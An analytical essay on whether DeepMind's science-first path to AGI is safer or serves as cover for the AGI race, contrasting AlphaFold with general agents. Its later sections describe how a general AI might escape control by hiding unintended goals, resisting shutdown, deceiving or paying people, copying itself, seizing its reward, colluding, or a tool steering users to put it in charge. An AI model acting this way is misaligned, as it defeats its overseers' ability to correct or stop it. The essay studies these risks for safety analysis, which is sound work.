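# Science-first AGI at DeepMind: a safer path or a cover for the AGI race

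## DeepMind, AGI and the two readings of its science

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence laboratory in London. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in 2010, Google bought it in 2014, and it has been called Google DeepMind since 2023. Most people who have heard of it know it for either AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize, or Gemini, the family of large general-purpose models behind Google's chatbot and the AI answers in its search engine. The dispute over the laboratory is about how these two products are related.

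DeepMind's founders aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do almost any cognitive task at human level. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) recalled that in 2010 many people thought the idea was science fiction, decades from reality. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) said that DeepMind began as a laboratory to build AGI, and he ended by describing AGI as the ultimate general-purpose tool for understanding the universe. In Mint's October 2026 profile, *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, he gives his motto as solving intelligence, then solving everything else.

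In that motto, science is both the purpose of AGI and the second step. "Science-first AGI" is the stronger claim that developers should build AGI for discovery and should preferably reach it through scientific work, before they turn to mass products. The motto includes the purpose but doesn't specify how to reach AGI.

### Chronology

- 2014: Google bought DeepMind, for $650 million according to Mint, though some reports at the time went as low as $400 million.
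- March 2016: AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 at Go, a board game with more possible positions than there are atoms in the universe.
- 2020: AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures to within about the width of an atom at CASP, a blind competition for such predictions, and CASP's co-founder John Moult called the problem "largely solved".
- April 2023: Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's other large AI research team, and put Hassabis in charge of both.
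- October 2024: Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper won half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold 2.
- July 2026: the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team, and the company confirmed the moves, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*.
- 5 August 2026: Hassabis gave up the post of chief executive to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, as Pichai and Hassabis, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, told staff.

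The list omits the release of the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022 by OpenAI, a rival laboratory in San Francisco. Google feared for its search business and declared a "code red", as Nolan (2026) recounts in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. The merger followed within months. Alba and Love (2023), reporting for Bloomberg, described it as Google's latest move to keep from falling behind in the AI race. In *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis gave staff a compatible but more positive reason. They said the combined unit would speed up Google's progress, and that one of its first big projects would be a series of powerful models that handle more than text, which became Gemini.

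### Four technical terms

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. To train one, engineers feed it an example, measure how far its output is from the right answer, and adjust the values slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times. Nobody writes down the rule the network ends up using. Engineers trained AlphaFold 2 on examples from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades, and it could then predict the shapes of other proteins.

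Reinforcement learning trains a system using a score when there are no right answers to copy. The system tries different moves, and training makes those that came before a good score more likely. DeepMind started with Atari video games. Its system played Pong for months without winning a point. By Mint's account, it was still poor at Breakout after 100 games, as good as any human after 300 and better than any human after 500. AlphaGo mastered Go largely by playing against itself.

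A large language model is a neural network that engineers train on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. To do this well across everything people write, the network has to pick up grammar, a great many facts, programming languages and some of the patterns of reasoning. Developers then train the model further, partly by reinforcement learning, so that it follows instructions and answers questions. The resulting model is general because it can draft a letter, fix a program and explain what a protein does. In this dispute, AlphaFold is called a narrow system because it is of little use to anyone who does not have a question about molecules.

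An AI agent is a system that takes actions towards a goal and chooses its own steps. Today's agents mostly consist of a language model in a loop. The model picks a step, ordinary software carries it out (by running code or opening a web page, for example), and the model uses the result to pick the next step. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* contrasts agents with older chatbots, which wait for instructions, and reports that Hassabis said in May 2026 that present agents are in effect a practice run for AGI. The difference matters for safety because a person still has to act on a chatbot's bad answer, whereas an agent may already have taken the bad action itself. AlphaGo was also an agent, but it could only place stones on a Go board.

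### The two readings

On the safer-path reading, AlphaFold proved that AI can deliver much of what people want from it without anyone building a machine that does everything. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence and pursues no goals in the world. Laboratories can check its predictions against the protein's actual shape, as the organisers of CASP did by scoring entrants against structures that experimenters had not yet released. Hassabis told his Nobel audience that DeepMind had consulted more than 30 experts in biosecurity and bioethics, had given away predictions for over 200 million proteins, and had seen more than two million researchers in 190 countries use them. He also listed DeepMind systems for weather forecasting, new materials and the control of fusion plasma. Enough systems of this kind would remove a good part of the case for hurrying towards AGI, since medicine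 and energy were among the main reasons to hurry. Hassabis has said that, had the choice been his, he would have left AI in the laboratory for longer and done more work like AlphaFold. On this view, the chatbot race diverted DeepMind from a good approach to which it could still return.

The cover reading starts from DeepMind's founding aim, which was to build AGI. The company chose games, then proteins, to show that its methods worked. This brought it a Nobel Prize and press coverage that the head of a large corporate AI programme does not normally get. Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026) recalls a cover profile that presented Hassabis as less a corporate executive than a "scientist-philosopher". The science also helped with hiring. Pushmeet Kohli, who now runs DeepMind's scientific work, says in the October profile that he had expected to talk to a chief executive when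 Hassabis recruited him a decade ago, and came away with the impression of a scientist. DeepMind could then use the people and goodwill that science attracted for its general-purpose models. When Google wanted to catch up with its rivals, managers moved most of AlphaFold's original authors to other work, much of it on Gemini. Jumper spent part of 2026 on a team to improve Google's coding models before he left for Anthropic, another rival. If AlphaFold had been the plan, the argument runs, Google DeepMind would have built more teams like it instead of treating it as a showpiece that had served its purpose.

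The break-up of the team is the most vivid evidence for that second argument, but it is weaker than it appears. In *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, Randolph reports a DeepMind spokesperson's statement that many of the moves were more than a year old by August 2026, and adds that the public database and prediction server remain available. Some of AlphaFold's authors moved to other scientific work, on enzyme design, fusion and genomics, and others to Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Moult found the decision unsurprising, since DeepMind had done what it set out to do. 凤凰网科技's *哈萨比斯过河拆桥？* (2026), one of the few published pieces to voice the suspicion directly, uses a Chinese idiom for tearing down the bridge after crossing the river to describe Hassabis and his prize. It also places the break-up in a wider pattern, in which technology companies from DeepMind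 to ByteDance are reconsidering the purpose of their AI-for-science teams as competition takes up computing power and staff.

Moult also said that DeepMind picked protein structure because it was a problem where the company could show cleanly whether it had succeeded, and could "genuinely show themselves" as well as the world. His remark fits either reading, because a result that outsiders can check makes AlphaFold attractive as a model of safe AI and also made it excellent publicity. Nobody can infer from the choice of problem alone which of the two DeepMind was after. It may well have been after neither, and simply wanted to know whether the method worked.

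### The questions the readings mix

A person can accept both readings at once, because they answer different questions.

One question is whether narrow scientific systems with checkable results are safer than general agents. The answer does not depend on DeepMind. The relevant evidence is how much harm such systems could do if misused (a risk that gave DeepMind some reason to consult biosecurity experts), how reliable the checks are, and whether narrow systems can do enough of the useful work to make general ones unnecessary.

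The record is mixed on whether DeepMind ever followed that path. Kohli told the Financial Times that for nine years the strategy of his science programme was to give each project one concrete grand challenge, which looks like the narrow path. But in the Nobel lecture Hassabis presented AlphaGo and AlphaFold as two uses of a single recipe, which he called a very general solution: learn a model of some environment from data or simulation, then use it to guide a search towards a defined objective. He said a problem suits AI if it has a huge space of possible answers, a clear measure of success, and either plenty of data or a good simulator. Problems that meet the second condition tend to have checkable results, but the reason Hassabis gave for that condition was that the system needs something to optimise against, not that it was safer. So DeepMind may have produced checkable science for years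 because its methods needed a score, and not because anyone had decided this was the prudent way to AGI. If so, one would expect the laboratory to move on once language models made broad systems practical without a score for every task, which is roughly what happened. The lecture slides alone are not enough to establish this explanation.

Whether the science served as cover is even harder to establish. The claim worth testing is that scientific work made the pursuit of general capabilities look better, or draw less scrutiny, than it otherwise would have. This could have happened without anyone intending it. The stronger claim, that the science concealed the pursuit of AGI, fails because DeepMind's leaders have been public about that goal for most of the company's life. Testing the weaker claim would ideally mean comparing DeepMind with a version of itself that never built AlphaFold. Since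 no such company exists, the available evidence is indirect, such as how DeepMind used its science when it hired people and when it argued for building larger models.

Whether narrow scientific AI is safer and whether DeepMind used it as cover are separate questions. If narrow science is safer but DeepMind never meant to stop there, AlphaFold is still a good argument for a policy that DeepMind did not adopt. If DeepMind pursued science sincerely until ChatGPT pushed it to change course, Gemini could still have benefited from the prestige of that work, because the researchers' motives in 2020 do not determine how the company uses its reputation in 2024. Someone could also doubt the safety claim, because a tool for designing helpful molecules can help design harmful ones, and still conclude that DeepMind did not use science as cover.

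Hassabis's new role can be used to support several conclusions. He told staff in August 2026 that AGI felt "close at hand", that Google DeepMind had become the "AI engine room of Google", and that he would now spend more of his time on curing disease. An admirer can see this as a scientist returning to his original purpose. Engineers who spoke anonymously to Nolan saw the reshuffle as a loss of independence for the laboratory, which a Google spokesperson disputed. Either way, the change is evidence about who directs Google DeepMind in 2026, but it has no bearing on whether a protein predictor is safer than an agent, and very little on why DeepMind built a protein predictor.

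## What Hassabis means by AGI for science

When Hassabis sought funding in 2010, his motto about solving intelligence and then everything else was also his business plan. In a conversation at Stanford published by McDowell (2026), he recalled that it confused the few venture capitalists he could find in Britain, "but we really meant it". He said solving intelligence meant building AGI, and ideally understanding the nature of intelligence on the way. "Everything else" meant medicine and the big questions in science, such as the nature of time and reality.

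Few people would guess that second meaning from the words. Whipple (2018), in the Times Magazine article *Probably the smartest brain in Britain*, described the mission as using AI to solve everything "in our lives". Hassabis has loosened the phrase too, telling the Stanford audience that "everything else" now covers much more than science and medicine, such as productivity, though he has tried to focus his own work on science and medicine. At Cambridge in 2025, according to the University of Cambridge's *Driving scientific discovery with AI*, he ended with the same thought about AGI as in his Nobel lecture, but he was also "very excited" about an assistant people would carry on a phone or in glasses.

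Hassabis's definition of AGI relies more on science than his list of uses does. *AI will help us understand the very fabric of reality* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2024), an essay he wrote with the senior Google executive James Manyika, defines AGI as a system that can do "almost any" cognitive task, and attributes that definition to DeepMind's founding mission. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a conversation between the two men for the journal Daedalus, Hassabis instead requires all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, and says this was always his definition. He suggests testing a system by training it on what people knew up to 1910 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that solving a problem like protein folding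 would not be enough. He wants a new theory of physics, as well as new genres of art and physical skill.

Under a definition like that, AGI would almost automatically be useful to science, because a system that could not do first-rate science would not count as AGI. The claim that science needs AGI requires a separate argument.

### Purpose, order and patience

People use "science-first" for three claims that Hassabis usually makes together.

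The purpose claim is that AGI is for science. It appears in the motto and in the 2024 essay, where the promise of AGI is that it could advance our understanding of the world and help with society's greatest challenges. A company could fully accept this claim and still release a chatbot to pay for its computers.

The order claim is that narrow scientific systems should come before general products. Hassabis gave his clearest version in the spring of 2026 to the interviewer Abram, in *The hardest problem AI ever solved with Google DeepMind CEO*. He said people did not have to wait for AGI to start benefiting from AI. Laboratories could have built many AlphaFolds and many companies like Isomorphic Labs, which could have produced cures, energy sources or new materials while work on AGI continued. Such systems might use general algorithms developed for AGI without being general themselves. In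 his account, narrow systems would come before mass products but alongside AGI research.

The patience claim is that developers should build AGI as carefully as scientists run a research programme. Soon after ChatGPT went viral, Hassabis told Time, "I would advocate not moving fast" (*DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution*). In the Daedalus conversation he contrasted the scientific method with a "hacker mentality" of building first and asking questions later, though he granted that the hacker's way is amazing for progress. He told Abram that ideally the best scientists would have worked together, in something like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and made sure they understood each step before taking the next. He thought this might take "a decade or even two decades longer".

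Hassabis is willing to give up one or two decades for a more careful version of AGI, which is a lot of time for the head of an AI laboratory. DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg predicted in 2010 that AGI would take 20 years, and The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* reports that Hassabis considers the field "pretty much on track". Adding one or two decades to Legg's date of 2030 puts the careful version somewhere between 2040 and 2050.

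The purpose claim on its own is a reason to hurry. If AGI will cure diseases, a twenty-year delay would mean a great many preventable deaths, and someone who believed only the purpose claim should find Hassabis's ideal world appalling. The order claim makes the delay tolerable, because narrow systems would supply some of the cures in the meantime. The two claims are therefore more coherent together than separately, but the combined position depends on narrow systems being able to do a large share of the useful work.

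### "If I'd had my way"

The most quoted remark on this subject comes from an interview Hassabis gave the Guardian at DeepMind's London offices. *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'* (Crouse, 2025) had reported on the interview by 5 August 2025. Hassabis said that if he'd had his way, he would have left AI in the lab for longer and, in the words Abram later read back to him, "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that". He must have used "AI" to mean chatbots and the language models behind them, since AlphaFold is AI too and DeepMind made its predictions available to anyone.

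The remark commits him to the order claim and to the view that the world could have had at least some of the medical gains from AI without general products. He stood by the remark when Abram raised it, agreeing with her account and expanding on it at length.

The remark does not commit Hassabis to a policy for the present. He was describing what he would have chosen, which was to keep AI in the laboratory "for longer", not permanently. He told Abram that although he is a scientist first, he is also a pragmatic engineer who has to deal with the world as he finds it. He also did not say that releasing chatbots did more harm than good. He gave Abram several benefits of how things turned out: progress is faster, the public can use systems only three to six months behind those in the laboratories, society gets used to the technology in stages, and developers learn things from millions of users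 that no in-house testing would show them.

The remark is also weak evidence about safety. As quoted, it is about cures that people might have had, and it doesn't mention danger. In the same interview, by Crouse's account, Hassabis said that the leading laboratories already had systems comparable to ChatGPT but held them back because of flaws such as hallucination, in which a model confidently states something false. He added that nobody, including OpenAI, had fully understood how much value people would get from the systems despite the flaws, and said "you can be a bit too close to your own technology". So the language models stayed in the laboratory partly because their makers underrated them, rather than out of prudence. Still, Hassabis did not invent the cautious reason in 2025, since he had urged caution in Time more than two years earlier.

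### The argument from discovery to AGI

Hassabis makes his case in pieces, across essays, lectures and interviews. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Scientific discovery is among the most valuable things people can pursue.
2. Human scientists, with the tools they have, make progress too slowly on the problems that matter most.
3. AI can speed up discovery enormously.
4. To do this across science, the AI has to be general.
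5. Given enough time and care, developers can build such a system safely.
6. So developers should build AGI, and should build it for science.

The first premise needs little defence, but it combines two kinds of value. In the Daedalus conversation, Hassabis said the benefits he most wanted to see were in human health, especially for diseases that fall hardest on poorer countries, and then in energy, climate and the environment. He also described himself as haunted since childhood by questions about time, gravity and consciousness. A cure for malaria and an answer to what time is would both be discoveries, but the cure is much more urgent, and this difference creates a problem at the fourth premise.

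Hassabis supports the second premise with a strong example, protein folding, and a weaker one, fundamental physics. A typical protein could in principle fold into about 10^300 shapes, too many for any computer to list before the universe ended, and finding a single structure by experiment could take a student's whole doctorate. In physics, he sees little progress on the deepest questions in more than fifty years, which he attributes partly to their complexity. Complexity may well be part of the reason, but physicists may also lack experiments that would decide between their theories, and a cleverer theorist would not help much with that.

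The third premise has the best evidence. In its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played Move 37, which a Go teacher would have scolded a pupil for playing. A hundred or more moves later, the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place. Hassabis says this was the sign he had been waiting for that a learning system could find something new and not just copy its examples. He says the AlphaFold project started as soon as the team got back from Seoul. AlphaFold then predicted more protein structures in months than experimenters could have determined in centuries.

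Hassabis supports the fourth premise, the need for generality, by arguing that a general learning system can be applied to almost anything, and that there are too many big questions for anyone to tackle one at a time in a single life. He expects the largest advances of the next ten to twenty years to come from combining distant fields, which favours a system that knows more than one of them. He also thinks that asking the right question is the hardest part of science, and that present systems can't do it. These arguments rest on an older conviction about what counts as intelligence. As a student he watched Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, and was unimpressed because the machine could not even play tic-tac-toe. He told Abram that the intelligence was in the minds of the programmers and the grandmasters who advised them.

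### AlphaFold without AGI

The fourth premise is the weakest, mainly because AlphaFold, DeepMind's most famous result, didn't require a general system. AlphaFold answered a fifty-year-old challenge in biology, and Hassabis describes it as a narrow AI that serves one purpose "and only that purpose". He showed in his Nobel slides that its engineers built evolutionary and physical constraints on proteins into the network's design, and this specialised knowledge helped. More than three million researchers have since used the predictions. Some of them combined AlphaFold with experimental data to work out the structure of the nuclear pore complex, a huge ring of protein that opens and closes to let material in and out of the cell's nucleus.

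Hassabis could answer that AlphaFold came out of AGI research. This is true, since the team carried over ideas it had developed for Go. But it shows only that research into general methods produces useful results along the way, not that anyone has to finish the project and build a system that can do everything. A government that accepted the point could fund the research for decades, use the tools it produced, like AlphaFold, and never try to complete an AGI.

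Hassabis has a better answer, which is that current methods suit problems that meet certain conditions, including a clear objective and enough data. Protein folding barely met them. Few structures were known by machine learning standards, and most people in the field expected to wait another ten or twenty years for enough data and good enough algorithms. No comparable databank exists for consciousness, and nobody knows how to write a program that scores a theory of time. Questions like these may require something closer to a general scientific mind. AlphaFold cannot refute that, because people chose the problem, defined success and collected the data beforehand.

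Another reply is that AlphaFold has not yet cured anyone. Abram told Hassabis that she had struggled to find a drug available now that AlphaFold had helped speed up. He did not name one, but said that some such drugs were in clinical trials and that he hoped to see dozens within a few years. Drug development takes about ten years on average, only about a tenth of candidates get through the clinical stages, and finding a protein's shape is one small part of the work. Chemists still have to find a compound that binds to the right place on the protein and to nothing else in the body.

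This is a real limit on what AlphaFold proves. One narrow system turned out not to be enough, but the remedy Hassabis describes is to build several more narrow systems. In a Royal Society discussion in June 2026, transcribed as *AI and science with Demis Hassabis* (2026), he said Isomorphic Labs was developing half a dozen more AlphaFold-like systems to predict toxicity and other properties of a candidate drug. He had told Abram that the company was working on 18 or 19 drug programmes, from heart disease to cancer.

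This leaves a mismatch in Hassabis's argument. Cures, clean energy and new materials make AGI sound urgent, but he says a world of AlphaFolds could have been delivering them already. The benefits that do seem to need AGI, new theories of physics and an account of consciousness, can wait. In the Daedalus conversation, he says that for the next decade or so scientists should think of AI as a tool, with human experts supplying the hypotheses and working perhaps ten or a hundred times more efficiently. This is hard to reconcile with his statement to the Royal Society that AGI is only a few years away. If people can supply the questions and narrow tools can make them a hundred times faster at answering, it could be a long time before the lack of a general system became the main limit on medicine.

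No one knows how long this will take. Some diseases arise from cascades of many mutations, and Hassabis thinks these will be among the hardest to trace. Much of medicine may turn out to be more like the problem of consciousness than like protein folding, with scattered data and no clear measure of success. The fourth premise would then regain much of its force. AlphaFold shows that the premise is false for one important problem, but we don't yet know how many other problems are like it.

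### Alignment and the condition of time

The fifth premise, that developers can build AGI safely, depends on solving alignment, which means making an AI system do what its makers intend. Hassabis told Abram that he worries about people using AI to cause harm, and about the AI itself going wrong as systems begin to complete whole tasks on their own. He called it an "incredibly hard technical challenge" to specify goals clearly enough and to build guardrails that a more capable system could not get around. The publisher's summary of the Royal Society discussion lists among its main points that the alignment problem is not solved.

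His optimism depends on having enough time. He wrote in the 2024 essay that human ingenuity will solve the technical and ethical challenges "with enough time and care", and he told the Guardian he was a cautious optimist "if we're given the time". But he told the Royal Society that scientific understanding of these systems lagged behind their performance and that commercial chatbots had added fuel to the fire. He also said he was not sure society had made good use of the warning it had been given.

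If we take Hassabis at his word, the condition does not hold. His argument supports building AGI slowly. To justify building it at the speed of 2026, he needs another premise, presumably about what rivals would do if DeepMind held back, and the case for AGI in science does not establish that premise. Unsolved alignment also makes the fourth premise harder to defend. If narrow systems could produce most of the cures, a developer would need a very good reason to add a general system that nobody yet knows how to control.

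### AGI as the destination

Hassabis does not want to stop at narrow tools, although someone who did could use nearly everything in the last few paragraphs. On the purpose claim, AGI is the instrument science has needed. On the order claim, narrow systems bring benefits while researchers build AGI. On the patience claim, researchers still build AGI, but a decade or two later than they otherwise would. When Manyika asked him what they would be talking about in 2050, Hassabis hoped it would be life after the field had "safely stewarded AGI into the world".

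Hassabis told Kantrowitz that large foundation models (such as Gemini, which developers train on very broad data and then adapt to many uses) will be the key component of the final AGI systems: "Of that, I'm sure." He was unsure only whether they would be enough on their own or whether AGI would also need one or two more breakthroughs. He may regret when and how such models reached the public, but he would have wanted somebody to build them.

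More tools like AlphaFold would not change Hassabis's mind about building AGI, because he wants some things from it that they could not provide. At Stanford he called AI a fascinating scientific object, worthy of study in its own right, and said that AGI might help people understand creativity, dreaming and consciousness. He told Abram that building an intelligent artefact would give researchers something to compare with the human mind, and so show what is unique about the mind. A protein predictor could not be used for that comparison. Even if narrow tools cured every disease on his list, Hassabis would still have a scientific reason to build AGI, but it would be a much weaker reason than curing cancer to run the risks he describes.

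## Narrow systems, tools and agents

Hassabis would have preferred a history in which many systems like AlphaFold came before any chatbot. That sounds safer partly because it is hard to imagine anyone losing control of AlphaFold. People lose control of an AI system when it acts against the wishes of those responsible for it and they can no longer stop or correct it. Some people explain AlphaFold's apparent safety by saying that it is narrow, others by saying that it is a tool or that it is not an agent. These are different properties, and a system can have one without the others.

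### Breadth, autonomy and ability

Breadth of domain is the range of problems a system can handle. Autonomy of action is how far it chooses and carries out steps without a person approving each one. Level of ability is how well it performs its tasks. A pocket calculator has superhuman ability at arithmetic but almost no breadth and no autonomy. A thermostat acts all day without supervision but is good at very little.

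In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) defines AGI by the same properties, as the intersection of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence at levels that match or exceed the best humans. He thinks the danger lies in the combination, so he uses "Tool AI" for systems that avoid it, however capable they are. A tool usually means something narrower, a system that answers or computes on request and does not act on the world by itself. A self-driving car could count as Tool AI under Aguirre's definition, even though it does act on the world by itself.

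The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, writing with Cohen and other colleagues, defines agents differently in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They say that an agent rests on intelligence, affordances (the actions open to it) and goal-directedness (preferring one outcome in the world to another), each a matter of degree. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, can be brilliant but have no affordances. Their scheme treats breadth as part of intelligence and splits what I have called autonomy into the means to act and a reason to act.

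Separating means from goals is useful because a system can have one without the other. A script that can delete every file on a server has dangerous means but no goals. A small change in training can also introduce goals. In an example from the paper, a classifier that learns to give accurate probabilities for each category has no preference among them, but it acquires one if its engineers count one category double.

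### How AlphaFold 2 works

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, with a different letter for each of the 20 standard kinds. The user gives AlphaFold 2 this string, and the software searches databases for related sequences, mostly the same protein in other species, and lines them up in a table. If two positions far apart on the chain touch each other in the folded protein, a mutation at one tends to survive only with a matching mutation at the other, so positions that change together are probably close together in space.

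The neural network works on this table and a second one, which has an entry for every pair of positions in the chain. It passes information between the two tables many times, improving its estimate of how each pair is related. Another part of the network turns these estimates into three-dimensional coordinates for the atoms, and the software feeds the result back through the network a few times to refine it. The software also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. A score above 90 usually means that the position is very accurate. Positions that score below 50 are too unreliable to use, often because that stretch of the protein has no fixed shape.

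Researchers still struggle with some related problems, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*. For example, many proteins switch between several shapes as they work, and those shapes remain hard to predict.

Bengio and colleagues describe how people might lose control of a more general system. It might acquire a goal its makers didn't intend and resist being switched off so that it could pursue that goal. It might hide the goal until it was strong enough to act. It might persuade or pay people to help, break into computers, or copy itself. It might also take control of the mechanism that gives it its reward.

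AlphaFold 2 has none of these routes. Its training rewarded close agreement with coordinates in a fixed set of files, which gave it no goal in the outside world, and staying switched on would not have improved its score. It learned from protein sequences and structures, which contain nothing about biologists, passwords or off switches, so it has no way to represent a person it might deceive. It outputs coordinates and confidence scores, and cannot send messages or run programs. It also keeps no memory from one protein to the next, so it has nowhere to store a plan.

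All of this follows from the data, the training score and the form of the output, so nobody has to trust AlphaFold to behave well. AlphaFold is also far better than any human at its task, and doubling its accuracy would not give it any more information about off switches. This shows that high ability alone is not enough for loss of control.

### AlphaZero and a chatbot that only answers

AlphaFold is an easy case because it is both narrow and a tool. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is narrow but is an agent. Its engineers gave it the rules of chess, Go or shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), and it trained a separate network for each game by playing against itself. It chooses moves to win, explores thousands of possible continuations before each one, and plays better than any human. AlphaZero is not a worrying system, so having goals and plans is not enough to make an AI dangerous.

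AlphaZero isn't dangerous, because its goals and plans concern only the board. Bengio and colleagues point out that the whole "world" of Go fits on about a page of code, which contains the rules but no opponent who might get tired or pull out a plug. AlphaZero could not have learned to distract its opponent, since trying to do so never helped it in a training game. Turning it into a tool, by having it print its chosen move for a person to play, would make the world no safer.

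A language model that only answers questions is the reverse case. It is very broad and quite capable, but a person has to act on what it writes. By the usual definition it is a tool, though a much less secure one than AlphaFold. Its training text describes people, computers and off switches in detail. Most of that text comes from people with goals, and a model that predicts what they would write next has to reproduce their planning and sometimes their lying. Developers then usually train it further on human ratings, which reward answers for their effect on the reader.

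A programmer can also easily turn a model like this into an agent by running it in a loop with software that carries out its suggestions. AlphaFold in the same loop would only produce more protein structures. For a safety argument, whether a system acts now therefore matters less than what it would do if someone made it an agent.

| System | Breadth | Autonomy | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Protein structures | None; one prediction per request | Far above human |
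| AlphaZero | One board game per network | Full, but only on the board | Far above human |
| Language model that only answers | Most things people write about | Very little; a person must act | Uneven, expert in places |
| The same model in an agent loop | Most things people write about | Chooses and carries out steps on a computer | Uneven, expert in places |

### The safety argument

The case for narrow scientific systems generalises from the top row of the table and makes four assumptions. People can lose control only of a system that combines breadth, autonomy and ability. Scientific systems can be useful without breadth or without autonomy. They will not acquire the missing property as they become more capable, and the people who run them will not add it. If all four assumptions are true, a world that builds systems like AlphaFold instead of general agents is less likely to lose control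 of its AI. This leaves open whether that world would also get the hoped-for cures and what a malicious user could do with the tools.

The premise that loss of control takes all three properties is well supported. A system without broad knowledge can't outmanoeuvre people, one without means can't carry out its plans, and one with little ability fails. Bengio and colleagues claim that removing any one of their pillars of agency would deal with most, though not all, categories of loss-of-control risk. Because agency comes in degrees, their design eliminates goal-directedness and also greatly reduces affordances. They also accept that narrow agents might be safe to operate if their limits made the risk small enough.

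They also warn that several narrow systems might collude. How serious this risk is depends heavily on what makes each system narrow. A protein predictor and a weather model have no common language and nothing to coordinate on. But ten copies of a language model, each given a job title such as "chemist" or "lab manager", share a language and a great deal of knowledge about the world, and are narrow mostly because of their instructions.

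In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) is less worried about collusion, which he argues is fragile and easy for developers to disrupt. But he also devotes a chapter to the "ample risks" of a world without a single dominant agent. AI services could empower bad actors, addict their users, or make it easier for someone to build a dangerous agent. So the premise holds up reasonably well for the risk of losing control of the narrow system itself, but it covers much less of the risk from how people might use it.

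### Tools that make plans

The idea that advanced AI could remain a tool is older than AlphaFold. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group that worried about superhuman agents, for neglecting this possibility. His example, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps. It plans routes far better than he can, but it only shows him a route, and he does the driving.

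*Tools versus agents* sets out his definitions as two short procedures. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. The agent then takes that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely intermediate outcomes and the alternatives. If someone asks for a way to prevent human suffering, the software might find that either killing everybody or curing all diseases would work. An agent might carry out the first plan, whereas a tool would show it to a person, who would presumably object.

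Karnofsky's mechanism depends on the person who reads the summary. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern collects several reasons for doubt. The summary might leave out the drawback that people would care about most, or put it in the most attractive light. Users also check less as they come to trust a tool, as drivers do with satellite navigation. A separate post, *Tools want to become agents*, raises another problem. If someone asks a very capable tool for the best plan within the resources available, those resources include the AI itself. It may be the most powerful of them, so the best plan could well be to put the AI in charge.

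These objections are serious for a tool that plans in the human world. They have little force against AlphaFold, which predicts a shape and recommends no action. They have only slightly more against a program that searches for a molecule with a high chance of binding to a protein. That program does maximise something, but it can choose only among molecules, so it cannot recommend that people put it in charge. Narrowness therefore provides some of the protection that Karnofsky expected from the human reader. This suggests that, at least for science, it matters more that a system is narrow than that it is a tool.

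Drexler's proposal, which he calls Comprehensive AI Services, aims for general usefulness through a growing collection of services that each perform a bounded task, rather than through one agent that can do everything. Developers would use some of the services to build new ones. AI could then speed up its own development under human direction, without any single system that rewrites itself in pursuit of its own goals. Drexler argues that adding a general agent to the collection would have no compelling value, since people want the services and not the agent.

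In this scheme a service can have a narrow task and very broad knowledge. Drexler's favourite example is machine translation. Knowledge of law, cooking and football improves translation, and engineers already train translation systems on open-ended text, but the system's only job is to translate. This is plausible, and much of the most useful scientific AI may have to work this way. But it gives up one of AlphaFold's strongest protections, which is that AlphaFold cannot manipulate a user because it contains no knowledge of people. A superhuman translator would have a great deal of that knowledge, and we would have to rely on its training having kept it to the task. Drexler acknowledges that the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour call for further study.

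### Could a very good predictor develop goals?

The most ambitious attempt to fill that gap is Scientist AI, which Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to build (Booth, 2025, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*). The system is meant to be highly capable across a wide range of tasks without ever becoming an agent, because it only estimates how likely statements are to be true.

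The 2025 design has two parts. A "world model" proposes theories that would explain the data, and an "inference machine" uses them to answer questions. The system weights each theory by Bayes' rule:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × P(theory)

The last factor, the prior, favours simple theories. It falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write a theory down. If each bit halves it, a theory ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of the weight. To answer a question, the system takes a weighted average of all the theories' predictions. If two equally simple theories explain the data equally well, and one gives a drug a 90% chance of causing harm while the other gives it 10%, the answer is 50%. A normal neural network might settle on either theory and be confidently wrong.

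A predictor could still acquire goals in at least three ways. It could imitate the goals of the people who wrote its training data. Its training could reward it for changing the world, because a forecaster whose score included its later accuracy would do well if it made the world easier to forecast. Or training could happen to produce a network that contains a planner, which researchers call an inner optimiser, with aims that nobody rewarded.

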